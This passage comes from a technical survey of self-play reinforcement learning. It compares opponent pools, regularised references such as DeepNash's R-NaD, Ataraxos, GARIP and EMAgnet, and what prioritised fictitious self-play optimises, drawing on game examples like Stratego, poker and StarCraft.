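- **Full pool:** each new controller trains against a uniform mixture of all earlier adversaries and ordinary random sensor noise, much as in fictitious self-play.
- **Simultaneous training:** one controller and one adversary learn at the same time.

The arms race caused visible forgetting. Some controllers did badly when the sensors were accurate, and later ones relearned how to handle that case. Training with the full pool gave the best results with accurate sensors and with random noise in nearly all rounds, but controllers trained this way also lost some ability with accurate sensors after the eighth round. As described, the pool contained adversaries and noise but no error-free case, so training didn't require the controller to keep that skill.

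The researchers picked the best controller and adversary from each scheme and tested them against one another. The arms-race controller did best, producing 7.9% more power than the baseline even in its worst case. The reported worst cases for the other controllers were losses of 32% and 39%, the larger for a controller trained only on random noise. In this experiment, keeping old adversaries helped most under ordinary conditions, but the arms-race scheme, which discarded them, produced the most robust controller.

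This is weak evidence for discarding old opponents in general. It depends on one selected controller per scheme and five wind conditions, and Quick and colleagues warn that other random seeds would almost certainly give different results. The worst case also covers only the adversaries in the final comparison. During the arms race, adversaries consistently beat the controllers they had trained against, so a new adversary might well find a weakness in the winning controller too.

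### Deliberately weak opponents in poker

A policy can also learn to exploit other players' mistakes by training against its past versions. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a poker program against three groups of opponents: a league of its highest-rated past versions, a wider collection of past versions, and hand-written players with obvious flaws, such as a "maniac" that raises almost every time and a "folder" that gives up most hands.

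The network reads the previous hands against its current opponent, so it can recognise a habit and adjust. The researchers tested it on two small forms of poker, Kuhn and Leduc. Winnings are in big blinds, a standard unit of betting, per hand:

| Game | Flawed opponents | With previous hands | With previous hands hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc | seen in training | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| Leduc | new | 1.16 | 0.52 |
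| Kuhn | seen in training | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Kuhn | new | 0.10 | 0.03 |

A simpler program that trained only in a league won about 0.5 per hand against the familiar Leduc opponents, roughly as much as AlphaExploitem did without its memory. Much of the improvement therefore came from remembering the opponent's play. The experiments don't separate the effect of the wider collection of past versions from the effect of the flawed players.

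These are gains in average winnings against weak opponents. To check that AlphaExploitem hadn't sacrificed sound play, Murgoci and colleagues also tested it against a Nash equilibrium policy, and in Leduc it came close to breaking even. But this doesn't show that it is hard to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock breaks even on average against the equilibrium but loses every game to an opponent who always plays paper. An opponent might also fake a habit and then exploit AlphaExploitem's response to it. The main experiments don't include an opponent trained to beat AlphaExploitem.

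### Language models that play themselves

Self-play is now also used to train large language models, often with a different goal. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses text games to improve a model's general reasoning. One language model writes new two-player zero-sum games, and automatic tests reject faulty ones. The resulting set has 29 families of games, including the three original ones.

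The model first learns from games that a larger model played against itself. It then trains by the basic self-play loop, and the method as described has no pool of past versions.

The main results are scores on 13 reasoning tests. Learning from the larger model's games raised a small model's average from 45.5 to 62.5, and its own self-play raised it to 64.9. These scores don't measure forgetting in the sense used here, which would require games against earlier versions of the model. A model could improve at reasoning while cycling through strategies in one of the games. That may not matter much for Li and colleagues' purpose, as long as the games still provide useful practice.

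## DeepNash: stopping cycles without an opponent pool

DeepMind's DeepNash learned the board game Stratego by self-play against its current policy, without a league or opponent pool. Training penalized the policy for departing from a reference, which was a past version of the policy. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues presented the method in 2022, in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*.

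In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10-by-10 board and tries to capture the other's flag. Players learn what an enemy piece is only when it battles one of theirs. Each player can arrange their pieces in more than 10^33 ways, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker. Good play needs randomness, as in rock-paper-scissors, because a player who always hides the flag in the same corner or never bluffs is easy to beat.

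### Why unpenalised learning circles

Small learning steps make self-play circle in rock-paper-scissors, much as they do in the disc game. Suppose a policy plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, and a win scores +1 and a loss −1. Against a copy of the policy, rock earns s − p on average, paper r − s and scissors p − r. If training raises or lowers each probability in proportion to these payoffs, then

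dr/dt = r(s − p), dp/dt = p(r − s), ds/dt = s(p − r).

The three percentage growth rates, s − p, r − s and p − r, add up to zero, so the product r·p·s never changes. The product reaches its maximum, 1/27 (about 0.037), only at the even mixture. A policy that starts with 80% rock, 10% paper and 10% scissors has a product of 0.008, so it circles the equilibrium without converging to it.

Real training takes steps of finite size, which shrink the product, so the policy drifts outwards. Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, ran plain self-play on rock-paper-scissors for 5,000 steps with 10 random seeds. The final policies had an exploitability, summed over both players, of 1.999 out of a maximum of 2.

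### Penalise, settle, replace

DeepNash's method, Regularised Nash Dynamics or R-NaD, repeats three steps.

1. Choose a reference policy ρ.
2. Train by self-play, with a penalty for departing from ρ, until play settles.
3. Make the settled policy the new reference and start again.

The penalty is part of the reward. If the learner plays move a with probability π(a) and its opponent plays move b, the learner receives

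r(a, b) − η log(π(a)/ρ(a)) + η log(π(b)/ρ(b)),

where r(a, b) is the ordinary result and η sets the strength of the penalty. A move costs extra if the learner plays it more often than the reference does, and earns a bonus if the learner plays it less often. The last term credits the learner with its opponent's penalty, which keeps the game zero-sum.

Suppose η = 0.2, the reference plays all three moves equally, and the policy plays rock 80% of the time and paper and scissors 10% each. Rock then loses 0.2 × log(0.8/0.333), or about 0.18, while paper and scissors each gain about 0.24. With this reference, the penalty increases the product r·p·s everywhere except at the even mixture, so the policy spirals inward instead of circling.

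Of course, an engineer who already knew the equilibrium wouldn't need to train. Suppose the reference is instead the lopsided policy itself. The penalty now pulls towards rock while the game rewards paper, and play settles where the two balance, at 39% rock, 42% paper and 19% scissors. That is still not the equilibrium, but it makes a better reference for the next round:

| Round | Rock, paper, scissors after settling | Exploitability |
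|---|---|---|
| start | 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 39%, 42%, 19% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 29%, 39%, 32% | 0.10 |
| 3 | 32%, 33%, 35% | 0.016 |
| 4 | 33%, 33%, 34% | 0.010 |

If the reference never changed, exploitability would stay at 0.20.

The improvement isn't special to this example. Let x be the settled policy, x* an equilibrium, and D the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of difference that AlphaStar used in its penalty. Once play has settled, every move earns the same penalised reward. Averaging over the equilibrium's moves then gives, for any symmetric zero-sum payoff table,

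D(x*‖x) = D(x*‖ρ) − D(x‖ρ) − u(x*, x)/η,

where u(x*, x) is the equilibrium's average payoff against x. An equilibrium strategy can't lose on average in such a game, so u is never negative. Each round must therefore end closer to the equilibrium than its reference was, unless the policy has stopped moving. A smaller η lets each round cover more of the distance, but play then takes longer to settle.

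Unlike in fictitious play, the latest policy approaches the equilibrium, so a single network is enough. Training still uses past policies, but as references that the current policy is kept close to rather than as opponents. AlphaStar's penalty for straying from human play worked similarly, but its reference came from human games and stayed fixed.

The proof assumes that play settles exactly and that training covers every move, but neither holds in Stratego. According to *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026), DeepNash approximated the settled policy with a running average of the network's parameters and blended gradually from one reference to the next.

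The penalty's effect on forgetting is less direct. It acts only in positions that come up in training games, so it can't preserve a skill that those games no longer use. But it discourages the policy from dropping a move completely, which should keep a wider variety of positions in the games.

### DeepNash against people

In April 2022, DeepNash played on the website Gravon and won 42 of the 50 games that Perolat and colleagues counted. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2022) said that DeepNash had reached an all-time top-three ranking on the site and that its style of play converges to a Nash equilibrium, which makes it very hard to exploit.

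These games are poor evidence for the second claim. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, point out that most players had left Gravon by then, and that its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were facing a program or that its strategy was fixed, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. Sokota and colleagues built a rival program, but their objections concern the test conditions, not the number of wins.

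At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players who played it, including Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Those losses don't prove that it was exploitable, because even a perfect equilibrium policy can lose individual games and is only sure to break even on average.

Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly in a game this large, because that requires finding the best response to the policy across all the hidden arrangements. Games against people can reveal a weakness but can't rule out worse ones. A trained attacker, like the one that beat KataGo, would be a harder test. But when Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match, the company replied that DeepNash's code no longer works.

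### Ataraxos: a fixed reference and a fading penalty

Sokota and colleagues first presented their own Stratego program, Ataraxos, in November 2025, in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*. Like DeepNash, it learns by self-play without an opponent pool, and its training penalises departures from a reference policy when choosing moves. But this reference never changes. It picks a movable piece at random, then a random legal move for that piece. A separate network chooses the pieces' starting positions, and its training uses a bonus for variety instead of this penalty.

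A fixed reference keeps the policy away from the equilibrium as long as the penalty lasts, as the rock-paper-scissors example shows. Ataraxos therefore weakens the penalty during training while also making the network's updates smaller. Sokota and colleagues found that weakening the penalty too slowly left the program underdeveloped. When they weakened it too fast, the program improved quickly at first, but then lost its randomness, could learn little more and was often easy to exploit.

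A further penalty discourages each update from moving far from the policy that played the latest training games, because large updates drive an unpenalised learner outwards.

Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos searches during play. A second network guesses the opponent's hidden pieces. The program samples many of these guesses, plays forward from each candidate move using its own network for both sides, and averages the predicted results. It then makes one more penalised update to its policy, for the current decision only, and draws its move from the result. In the match version, the search played out 1,000 continuations, each up to 40 moves deep, in about 1.3 seconds.

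The penalty is essential in this search too:

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| No search | 2,095 |
| Full search | 2,218 |
| Search without the penalty towards the random-move policy | 2,174 |
| Search without the penalty towards the network's own policy | 1,733 |

Without the penalty that keeps it close to the network's policy, search made the program much worse than no search. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search then exploits quirks of the network that other opponents don't share. Plain self-play has the same weakness on a larger scale. The drop from 2,218 to 2,174 is less certain, because the two ratings' 95% intervals overlap.

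Ataraxos played 20 games against Niemeijer over three weeks, winning 15, losing 1 and drawing 4. Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, had time to prepare between games, and earned $100 for each win on top of his fee. These conditions made the match a much better test of exploitability than DeepNash's games on Gravon. In Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces a side, he lost a 50-game series 21–26, with 3 draws, to a version without search. He then lost a second series 14–31, with 5 draws, to the version with search, which arranged its pieces in the same way.

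Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million in 2025 prices, based partly on a DeepNash developer's memory of how long the training took. Ataraxos also used about a thirtieth as many games. The two systems differ in their networks, software and search as well as their references, so we can't tell from the match results which kind of reference is better.

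### When a moving reference helps

Savcı compared references more directly, in smaller games. His method, GARIP, uses a running average of the learner's past policies as its reference. He tested it against plain self-play, a fixed reference and a simplified R-NaD, which replaces its reference with a snapshot of the current policy at regular intervals. He kept the strength of each penalty constant.

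In two small poker games, Savcı could calculate exploitability exactly. At default settings, GARIP scored 0.076 in Kuhn poker (10 seeds) and 0.074 in Leduc (8 seeds). The simplified R-NaD scored 0.30 and 0.23, and plain self-play scored 0.37 and 0.74. These figures are for each method's average strategy, not its final policy. Savcı didn't tune R-NaD for poker and expects tuning would close much of the gap.

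For larger games, he estimated exploitability by freezing each policy and training a new attacker against it. One was the Coin Game, in which two players compete for coins on a grid. The others were four board games: Connect Four, Othello, Animal Shogi (a tiny form of shogi) and Hex. The table gives the attacker's average score in the Coin Game, over 10 seeds, and its win rate in the board games, over 8. Lower numbers mean a policy that was harder to exploit:

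| Game | Plain self-play | Averaged opponent, no penalty | Fixed reference | Snapshot | GARIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | −1.7 | 0.0 | +7.8 | −11.1 | −11.3 |
| Connect Four | 79% | 86% | 76% | 44% | 43% |
| Othello | 94% | 86% | 92% | 67% | 55% |
| Animal Shogi | 25% | 58% | 87% | 52% | 43% |
| Hex | 93% | 96% | 96% | 89% | 92% |

Some of the estimates are too low. A true best response can't do worse on average than a copy of the frozen policy, which would score zero in the Coin Game. An attacker that loses by 11 points is therefore far from a best response, and a stronger one might find weaknesses in the policies that look safest.

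In the Coin Game, Connect Four and Othello, both moving references made the policy much harder for these attackers to exploit. GARIP also trained against an averaged opponent, so its results alone don't separate the effect of the reference from that of the opponent. In the Coin Game, Savcı tried both kinds of moving reference with both kinds of opponent, and all four combinations scored between −11.1 and −12.3, a spread within seed noise. Averaging the opponent without any penalty scored about zero, so in that game past policies helped as a reference but not as opponents.

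Plain self-play did best in Animal Shogi. Its attacker's win rate fell from 52% to 35% to 28% at the three points in training that Savcı reports. Its policy also beat GARIP's in 59% of 2,048 games and the simplified R-NaD's in 67%. Savcı concludes that a moving reference helps when plain self-play cycles but is otherwise a hindrance.

That fits the theory, but Savcı infers cycling mainly from attackers' results that hardly improve during training, and a learner that is stuck would produce the same pattern. In Hex, for example, results stayed flat for every method, which Savcı attributes to a learner too weak for the game. Games between successive versions of each plain self-play run would show more directly which runs were cycling.

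A reference can also become too old. Savcı counted a Coin Game run as collapsed if the attacker came out ahead. With a snapshot replaced every 100 updates, none of 40 runs collapsed. At 200 updates 25% did, and at 800 updates 55%. GARIP had the same problem when its average moved too slowly. Its usual setting, which moves the average 1% of the way to the current policy at each update, produced no collapses in 40 runs. That average always lags about 100 updates behind the learner. A snapshot replaced every 200 updates lags by the same amount on average, but by twice as much just before each replacement. Savcı didn't test DeepNash's own schedule, with its gradual blending, so these collapse rates don't apply to it.

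### An average of past parameters

EMAgnet also uses a running average as its reference, but it averages the network's parameters. After each update, the reference's parameters θ_ref move a small step τ towards the current parameters θ:

θ_ref ← (1 − τ) θ_ref + τ θ.

Maidment and colleagues compared this with a fixed reference that plays every action equally often. They weakened the fixed reference's penalty during training, either linearly or along the kind of curve that Ataraxos used. They tested a biased form of rock-paper-scissors, a four-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, and Kuhn poker. In a second version of each game, players could also forfeit, which was always worse than playing on. In a third version, players chose a move by steering to a square on a grid and forfeited if they didn't reach one in time, so most sequences of actions were useless.

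All nine variants are small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. These are averages over 24 seeds:

| Game | Fixed reference, linear | Fixed reference, power law | EMAgnet, latest policy | EMAgnet, averaged policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.240 | 0.311 | 0.314 | 0.249 |
| Goofspiel | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
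| Biased rock-paper-scissors, forfeits | 0.338 | 0.436 | 0.275 | 0.201 |
| Goofspiel, forfeits | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| Kuhn poker, forfeits | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors, grid | 0.367 | 0.500 | 0.281 | 0.179 |
| Goofspiel, grid | 0.683 | 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| Kuhn poker, grid | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

Maidment and colleagues found no significant difference in ordinary biased rock-paper-scissors. In each of the other eight variants, at least one of EMAgnet's two policies was significantly less exploitable than both alternatives.

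The grid version of rock-paper-scissors suggests why. An even reference pulls the policy towards every action, including those that end in a forfeit. Once the penalty is weak enough for the policy to stop forfeiting, it is too weak to keep the policy mixing its moves, so the policy settles near a single move. EMAgnet's reference gradually drops the useless actions as the policy does, so the penalty can stay strong. But the reference isn't the only difference in the comparison, because Maidment and colleagues also let EMAgnet use a small bonus for even play.

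EMAgnet reduced the cycling but did not end it. In the grid game, its latest policy kept circling near the equilibrium, and the averaged policy was less exploitable (0.179, compared with 0.281 for the latest policy). The averaged policy may therefore be the better one to use after training, as well as a good reference during training.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) supports using the average in a much larger game, a real-time strategy game with hidden information. The agent trained for seven days on four GPUs by plain self-play, with a reward only for winning. A running average of its parameters was consistently stronger than the latest parameters. The agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings on the public ladder and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

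## What each training scheme was in effect aiming at

A reward for winning does not specify which opponents the learner has to beat, so two systems with the same reward can train towards different goals if they choose opponents differently. In *Pick Your Battles*, Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) therefore treat the choice of opponents as part of the objective. In a small cyclic game with three winning strategies, they trained one group of 15 policies against one another and a second group in which each policy played only itself. The choice of opponents alone made the two groups explore the game very differently.

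The choice matters much less in a game that follows Elo's formula. Garnelo and colleagues prove that in such a game, a small improvement against one opponent never makes the learner worse against another.

### Whom each learner had to beat

| Learner | Training opponents | What this rewards |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | The best network so far | Beating the latest self |
| AlphaZero | The current network | Beating the latest self |
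| KataGo | Itself, with a few games starting from ring-attack positions | Beating the latest self and handling known faults |
| Fictitious self-play | All past versions equally | A high average over the past |
| OpenAI Five | 80% current version, 20% past versions | Beating the latest self, with some weight on the hardest past versions |
| AlphaStar's main agents | 35% current main agents, 50% all frozen players, 15% past main exploiters and forgotten players | Beating the latest selves, the hardest past opponents and opponents trained to find faults |
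| AlphaStar's main exploiters | The main agents | Finding faults in the main agents |
| AlphaStar's league exploiters | All frozen players | Finding faults in the whole league |
| DeepNash | The current policy, with a penalty for departing from a past one | Beating the latest self without moving far from the reference |

The three Go programs fit the table loosely, because their networks learn to copy a search.

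Czarnecki and colleagues describe this kind of training as having two levels. A scheduler picks the opponents to beat, and a learning algorithm looks for any policy that beats them. The algorithm may find a policy that beats those opponents but is weak and easy for others to exploit. Their two examples are the exploits that people found in OpenAI Five and the exploiters in AlphaStar's league.

### Two policies, three opponents

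Suppose a learner has three frozen opponents, and training could turn it into either of two policies:

| Policy | Win rate against opponent 1 | Opponent 2 | Opponent 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| B | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Training against a uniform pool favours policy A, which has the higher average result. Self-play counts only the latest opponent, so it favours A when that is opponent 1 or 2 and B when it is opponent 3. Max-min ranks policies by their worst result, so it favours B.

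Either A or B could do better against an opponent trained to find its faults. An opponent trained against A should hold A to 30% or less, since it could copy opponent 3. One trained against B might do no better than the existing opponents, or it might discover a strategy that wins every game, because B's even results against three opponents don't limit how badly it could do against a fourth.

### What prioritised sampling minimises

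Prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP) lies between the uniform pool and max-min. Vinyals and colleagues describe it as an approximation to max-min but do not derive the exact quantity it improves. The derivation takes a few lines for an idealised learner with a frozen pool, accurate win rates and exact gradients.

Let xᵢ be the learner's win rate against player i, and let ℓᵢ = 1 − xᵢ be its loss rate. PFSP draws player i with probability ℓᵢ^p / Z, where Z is the sum of ℓⱼ^p over the pool. Training takes these probabilities as given and changes the network's weights to win more of the resulting games. The average step therefore points in the direction

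Σᵢ (ℓᵢ^p / Z) ∇xᵢ = −(1/Z) Σᵢ ℓᵢ^p ∇ℓᵢ = −[1 / ((p + 1)Z)] ∇ Σᵢ ℓᵢ^(p+1).

Here ∇ is the slope with respect to the network's weights. The last step uses the rule that the slope of ℓ^(p+1) is (p + 1)ℓ^p times the slope of ℓ. The factor in front of the final sum changes the length of the step but not its direction, so PFSP reduces

Σᵢ ℓᵢ^(p+1).

When p is a whole number and games have no draws, each term is the learner's chance of losing p + 1 games in a row to that player. With p = 0, the sum is the total loss rate, so training maximises the average win rate. With p = 1, the sum adds up the learner's chances of losing twice in a row to each player.

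The same method works for AlphaStar's other weighting, x(1 − x). Training then increases the sum of 3xᵢ² − 2xᵢ³, which happens to be the learner's chance of winning a best-of-three match against each player. The results for A and B are:

| Weighting | Quantity summed over the opponents | A | B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (p = 0) | Chance of losing one game | 0.90 | 1.05 | A |
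| (1 − x)^p, p = 1 | Chance of losing two in a row | 0.51 | 0.3675 | B |
| (1 − x)^p, p = 2 | Chance of losing three in a row | 0.345 | 0.129 | B |
| x(1 − x) | Chance of winning a best-of-three | 2.160 | 2.155 | A, narrowly |

The first three rows are losses, so lower is better. The preference switches from A to B when p is about 0.4.

As p grows, the largest loss rate dominates the sum and the target approaches max-min. Larger pools need a larger p to guarantee a close approximation. For n players, the (p + 1)th root of the sum lies between the largest loss rate and n^(1/(p+1)) times that rate. With p = 2, the upper limit is about 1.4 times the largest loss rate for three players and nearly 10 times for 900. For 900 players, p would have to be about 70 to guarantee that the root is within 10% of the largest loss rate.

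With p = 2, the value in DI-engine's code, many small weaknesses can outweigh a single large one. A player that always beats the learner adds 1 to the sum, while 899 players that each beat it in a fifth of games add about 7.2. But each percentage point gained against the unbeaten player counts 25 times as much as one gained against any of the others. This is why, in the earlier example of a rare exploit, PFSP kept the learner defending against the exploit, but only well enough to win 56% of those games.

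A learner can also improve under PFSP without winning more of its training games. Suppose it wins 50% of its games against each of two opponents, then learns to beat one of them every time. PFSP now schedules only the other opponent, so the learner still wins 50% of its training games, but with p = 1 the sum has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. The training win rate is therefore a poor measure of progress here, as it is in plain self-play.

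The derivation covers only part of AlphaStar's training. The main agents also play a fixed share of self-play games, so Z affects how much a PFSP game counts relative to a self-play game. The combined update is not guaranteed to reduce any single quantity. A real learner also learns little from an opponent it never beats, however much weight PFSP gives that opponent.

OpenAI Five's sampler comes closer to max-min if the pool stays frozen, because the reductions in a past version's score accumulate. If the learner stayed at policy A, the scores of opponents 1 and 2 would fall about 10 points below opponent 3's after 5,000 pool games, and the sampler would then be about 22,000 times as likely to pick opponent 3 as either of the others. The sampling rule has the same form as Exp3, a standard algorithm for choosing among options whose payoffs an adversary may control.

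But only a fifth of OpenAI Five's games were against the pool. Suppose opponent 1 is the latest version and all the pool games are against the learner's hardest opponent. Policy A then wins 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of its games and B wins 65%, so training still favours A even though it wins only 30% of games against its hardest opponent.

### A target that moves with the pool

PFSP's target stays fixed as long as the pool does, but adding one player can reverse its ranking of A and B. Suppose a fourth opponent joins, and A beats it in 90% of games while B beats it in 20%. With p = 1, A's sum rises from 0.51 to 0.52 and B's from 0.3675 to 1.0075, so A, with the lower sum, is now clearly better by this measure. Max-min also switches to A, because B's worst result is now 20%.

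AlphaStar's league gained a new player about every 70 minutes. Most additions probably changed the target very little, because a new copy of a main agent resembles the previous one. An exploiter with an unfamiliar strategy could change the target much more.

Adding a player to a pool can never raise a policy's worst result against that pool, so that result is an upper limit on how well the policy would do against the hardest possible opponent. Garnelo and colleagues argue that training against a fixed pool is a reasonable substitute for the full max-min problem if the pool is diverse enough. In a variant of rock-paper-scissors where they knew all the equilibrium strategies, they tested a related claim about evaluation. Scores against a diverse set of learned opponents matched the true scores better than scores against a set with little diversity did.

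The test was easier than it would be in StarCraft, where nobody can list the strategies that a diverse pool should contain. Even a pool of strong opponents can fail to reveal a serious weakness. KataGo's worst result against any set of ordinary strong Go programs would have been excellent until someone trained an attacker that exposed its ring weakness.

### Exploiters and the agents DeepMind kept

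AlphaStar's exploiters were given their own objectives because, as DeepMind wrote in its October 2019 post, "playing to win is insufficient". A main exploiter succeeds by beating a main agent. Wins and losses cancel out in games between league members, so the league as a whole cannot have been maximising its members' combined results.

An exploiter affects the main agents only through its frozen copies, each of which adds a term to the sum that PFSP reduces. If a copy has no useful strategy, the main agents beat it almost every time, so its term is close to zero.

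DeepMind kept only the main agents after training the published version of AlphaStar, so the main agents' training target is the one that matters, and their Elo ratings are more relevant than the relative population performance of the whole league. For the January 2019 version, DeepMind kept a set of agents, so relative population performance is the more relevant measure.

The sums above describe what training rewards from one pool to the next. Whether these steps served a larger target depends on which opponents are used to judge the system. Garnelo and colleagues distinguish trainers, the opponents a learner practises against, from evaluators, the opponents that determine how good it is. People can agree on a system's trainers but disagree about its target because they have different evaluators in mind. The evaluators could be every possible policy, the pool at a given moment or human players.

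### Equilibrium as the target

Huang and colleagues state that AlphaStar aims for a Nash equilibrium. They point out that league training was inspired by methods proven to converge to one. If they are right, every possible policy counts as an evaluator and the target is low exploitability.

AlphaStar's losses to uncommon strategies are evidence that it was exploitable, but they can't show whether it missed an equilibrium or reached a different goal. A league that aimed only to beat its own players, and succeeded, could have lost in the same way. The losses have been used to argue that AlphaStar's league was an inefficient way to approximate an equilibrium, but that argument assumes the league was aiming for one.

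Ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system, could help identify the league's target. If the target was low exploitability, each part of the league should lower the win rate that a newly trained attacker can achieve. This should hold even for parts that don't change the average win rate, and for attackers trained outside the league.

DeepMind's ablations match part of this prediction, since adding PFSP to self-play raised the lowest win rate against past versions but barely changed Elo. However, the opponents all came from the same kind of training as AlphaStar. DeepMind didn't report training a new attacker against each ablated agent, which would best test the equilibrium reading.

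AlphaStar's penalty for departing from human play is evidence that its training did not aim purely at an equilibrium. The penalty used a fixed reference, so a designer who wanted only an equilibrium would have had a reason to fade out the penalty, as Ataraxos's developers did. DeepMind may have kept it because exploration in StarCraft is so difficult, but the final training objective still included more than winning.

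Self-play training in Go would settle at perfect play if it got there, since no change would improve the result. But it can also settle on a strategy with a blind spot, if no small change by the learner would exploit the blind spot. KataGo's misjudgement of rings of stones seems to have been close to this second case.

The equilibrium reading fits DeepNash best, because its developers designed the changing reference to bring the policy closer to an equilibrium in each round.

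### A sequence of targets

Balduzzi and colleagues, by contrast, write that in a game with cycles we want agents to get stronger, "but against whom is unclear". They describe self-play as setting and mastering a series of objectives, with no single objective fixed in advance.

"Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games" proposes growing a population of policies instead of searching for a single best one. It represents the population by a shape called its gamescape. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its results against every member of the population, and the gamescape consists of these points and all their weighted averages.

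In rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the results against rock, paper and scissors are:

- rock: (0, −1, 1)
- paper: (1, 0, −1)
- scissors: (−1, 1, 0)

These three points form a triangle. The even mixture lies at (0, 0, 0), the only point in the triangle with no negative coordinate, which makes it the equilibrium. Adding a second copy of scissors doesn't change the triangle. In a transitive game, the gamescape is a line, and a new policy makes progress by extending the line at its strong end.

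Suppose a population contains only rock and paper. In the coordinates above, its gamescape is one edge of the triangle. Its best mixture against a population with all three moves is one third rock and two thirds paper, which loses by an average of 1/3 per game. Adding scissors to the first population raises the average to zero.

This is an example of a general result. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that if one population's gamescape contains another's, its population performance against any third population is at least as high. This measure is the same as DeepMind's relative population performance. It therefore gives a direction of progress even in games where no single policy is best. When a game follows Elo's formula, the measure compares the best member of each population.

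Enlarging the gamescape is a different goal from lowering exploitability. Balduzzi and colleagues imagine adding a rule that lets any player force a tie. An equilibrium policy is then trivial to find, because a player can tie every game. But the game still contains all its original strategies and counter-strategies, and a player who knows them can beat weak opponents instead of tying with them. Training toward an equilibrium would not reward a learner for discovering those strategies.

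The two targets favour different opponents. To enlarge the gamescape, Balduzzi and colleagues use rectified Nash response, which trains each policy in the equilibrium against the policies it already beats or ties. They show that training rock, paper and scissors against the moves that beat them would shrink the gamescape. PFSP's usual weighting resembles this second approach, since it concentrates on opponents that beat the learner.

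That needn't be a mistake in AlphaStar. In the disc game described at the beginning, the centre is the unexploitable policy. If rock, paper and scissors start equally spaced around the disc and each trains against the current version of the one that beats it, all three spiral into the centre, provided the gradient steps are small. The population loses its variety, but each member becomes harder to exploit. This is good if the engineer plans to keep only one policy, but bad if they want a varied set.

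Garnelo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from experiments with nine ways of matching policies in small populations. Focusing on stronger opponents made learners less exploitable, and focusing on weaker ones made them better exploiters. For each method, they trained 15 populations but analysed only the ten most diverse, so their comparisons may overstate how diverse the populations usually were.

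If training had no single target, ablations should rank the methods differently depending on how they are evaluated. This happened in DeepMind's short experiment, where self-play came second of four methods by Elo rating but last by its lowest win rate against past versions.

Garnelo and colleagues found another disagreement in StarCraft II. They trained populations of four agents with AlphaStar's network and human data, but without frozen copies or exploiters. They then tested the agents against a set of fixed strategies:

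| Training opponents | Best agent's average win rate | Share of Protoss unit types built |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent in the population | 47% | 89% |
| Every agent, for one learner; the next agent in a ring, for the others | 46% | 74% |
| Only itself | 44% | 53% |
| Rectified Nash response | 43% | 63% |
| The next agent in a ring | 30% | 74% |

The average win rates differ by up to 17 points, but every population scored zero on population performance against the same test strategies. That implies that for each population, at least one test strategy beat all four agents every time. Most of these methods therefore look better than the plain ring on average but no better in the worst case. The runs covered only 3 billion training steps, so longer training might have separated the methods on both measures.

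The full AlphaStar run fits less well with the view that training aimed at a sequence of different targets. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, which would be unlikely if each change of target had undone the previous gains. Any system with a growing pool of opponents literally has a sequence of targets, but the sequence can still act like a single target if the same policies do well by each one.

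DeepMind could test this with the payoff table it already has, by calculating each main agent's PFSP sum against the league's players from day 20 and again against all the players from day 44. If the two sums rank the main agents in nearly the same order, the target hardly changed in any way that mattered. Large reversals in the ranking would mean that the agents had trained for different goals at different times.

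### Success against people

Berner and colleagues at OpenAI stated that they wanted a policy with the highest possible chance of beating professional human players. OpenAI Five's training games contained no humans, so the developers built this goal into training by other means.

OpenAI randomised heroes and items because people might choose combinations that the program wouldn't. It kept moving to new versions of Dota 2 because human players used them. It also tested the program against amateurs and professionals during the project to measure progress. These choices changed the situations the program had to handle and the results the developers looked at, but not the reward for winning.

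DeepMind made similar choices for AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues say they used human data partly to make the agents robust against likely human play, and they warn that strategies discovered by self-play alone may not work against people. AlphaStar could also select units anywhere on the map more flexibly than a person can, but it didn't seem to take advantage of this, which they attribute to the human data.

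People as evaluators would also explain why DeepMind chose Battle.net for the final test, which measured success against people much better than exploitability.

This reading doesn't fit AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero nearly as well, because they learned without human games and their main published matches were against other programs.

If success against people was the target, removing the human-oriented parts should reduce the program's win rate more against humans than against other versions of itself. No published ablation tests this. DeepMind tested agents without human data only against other programs. The agent trained without any human data hardly learned the game, so that experiment can't show whether the data helps specifically against people. The test opponents also came from training that began with human games, which may have favoured human-like play.

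OpenAI's experiment with the number of heroes has a similar limitation. Berner and colleagues found that training with more heroes slowed early progress only modestly. To compare the versions fairly, they rated each one in games with the smallest set of heroes. These ratings measure how much a larger set slows progress, but not whether the extra variety helps against people who choose unfamiliar teams.

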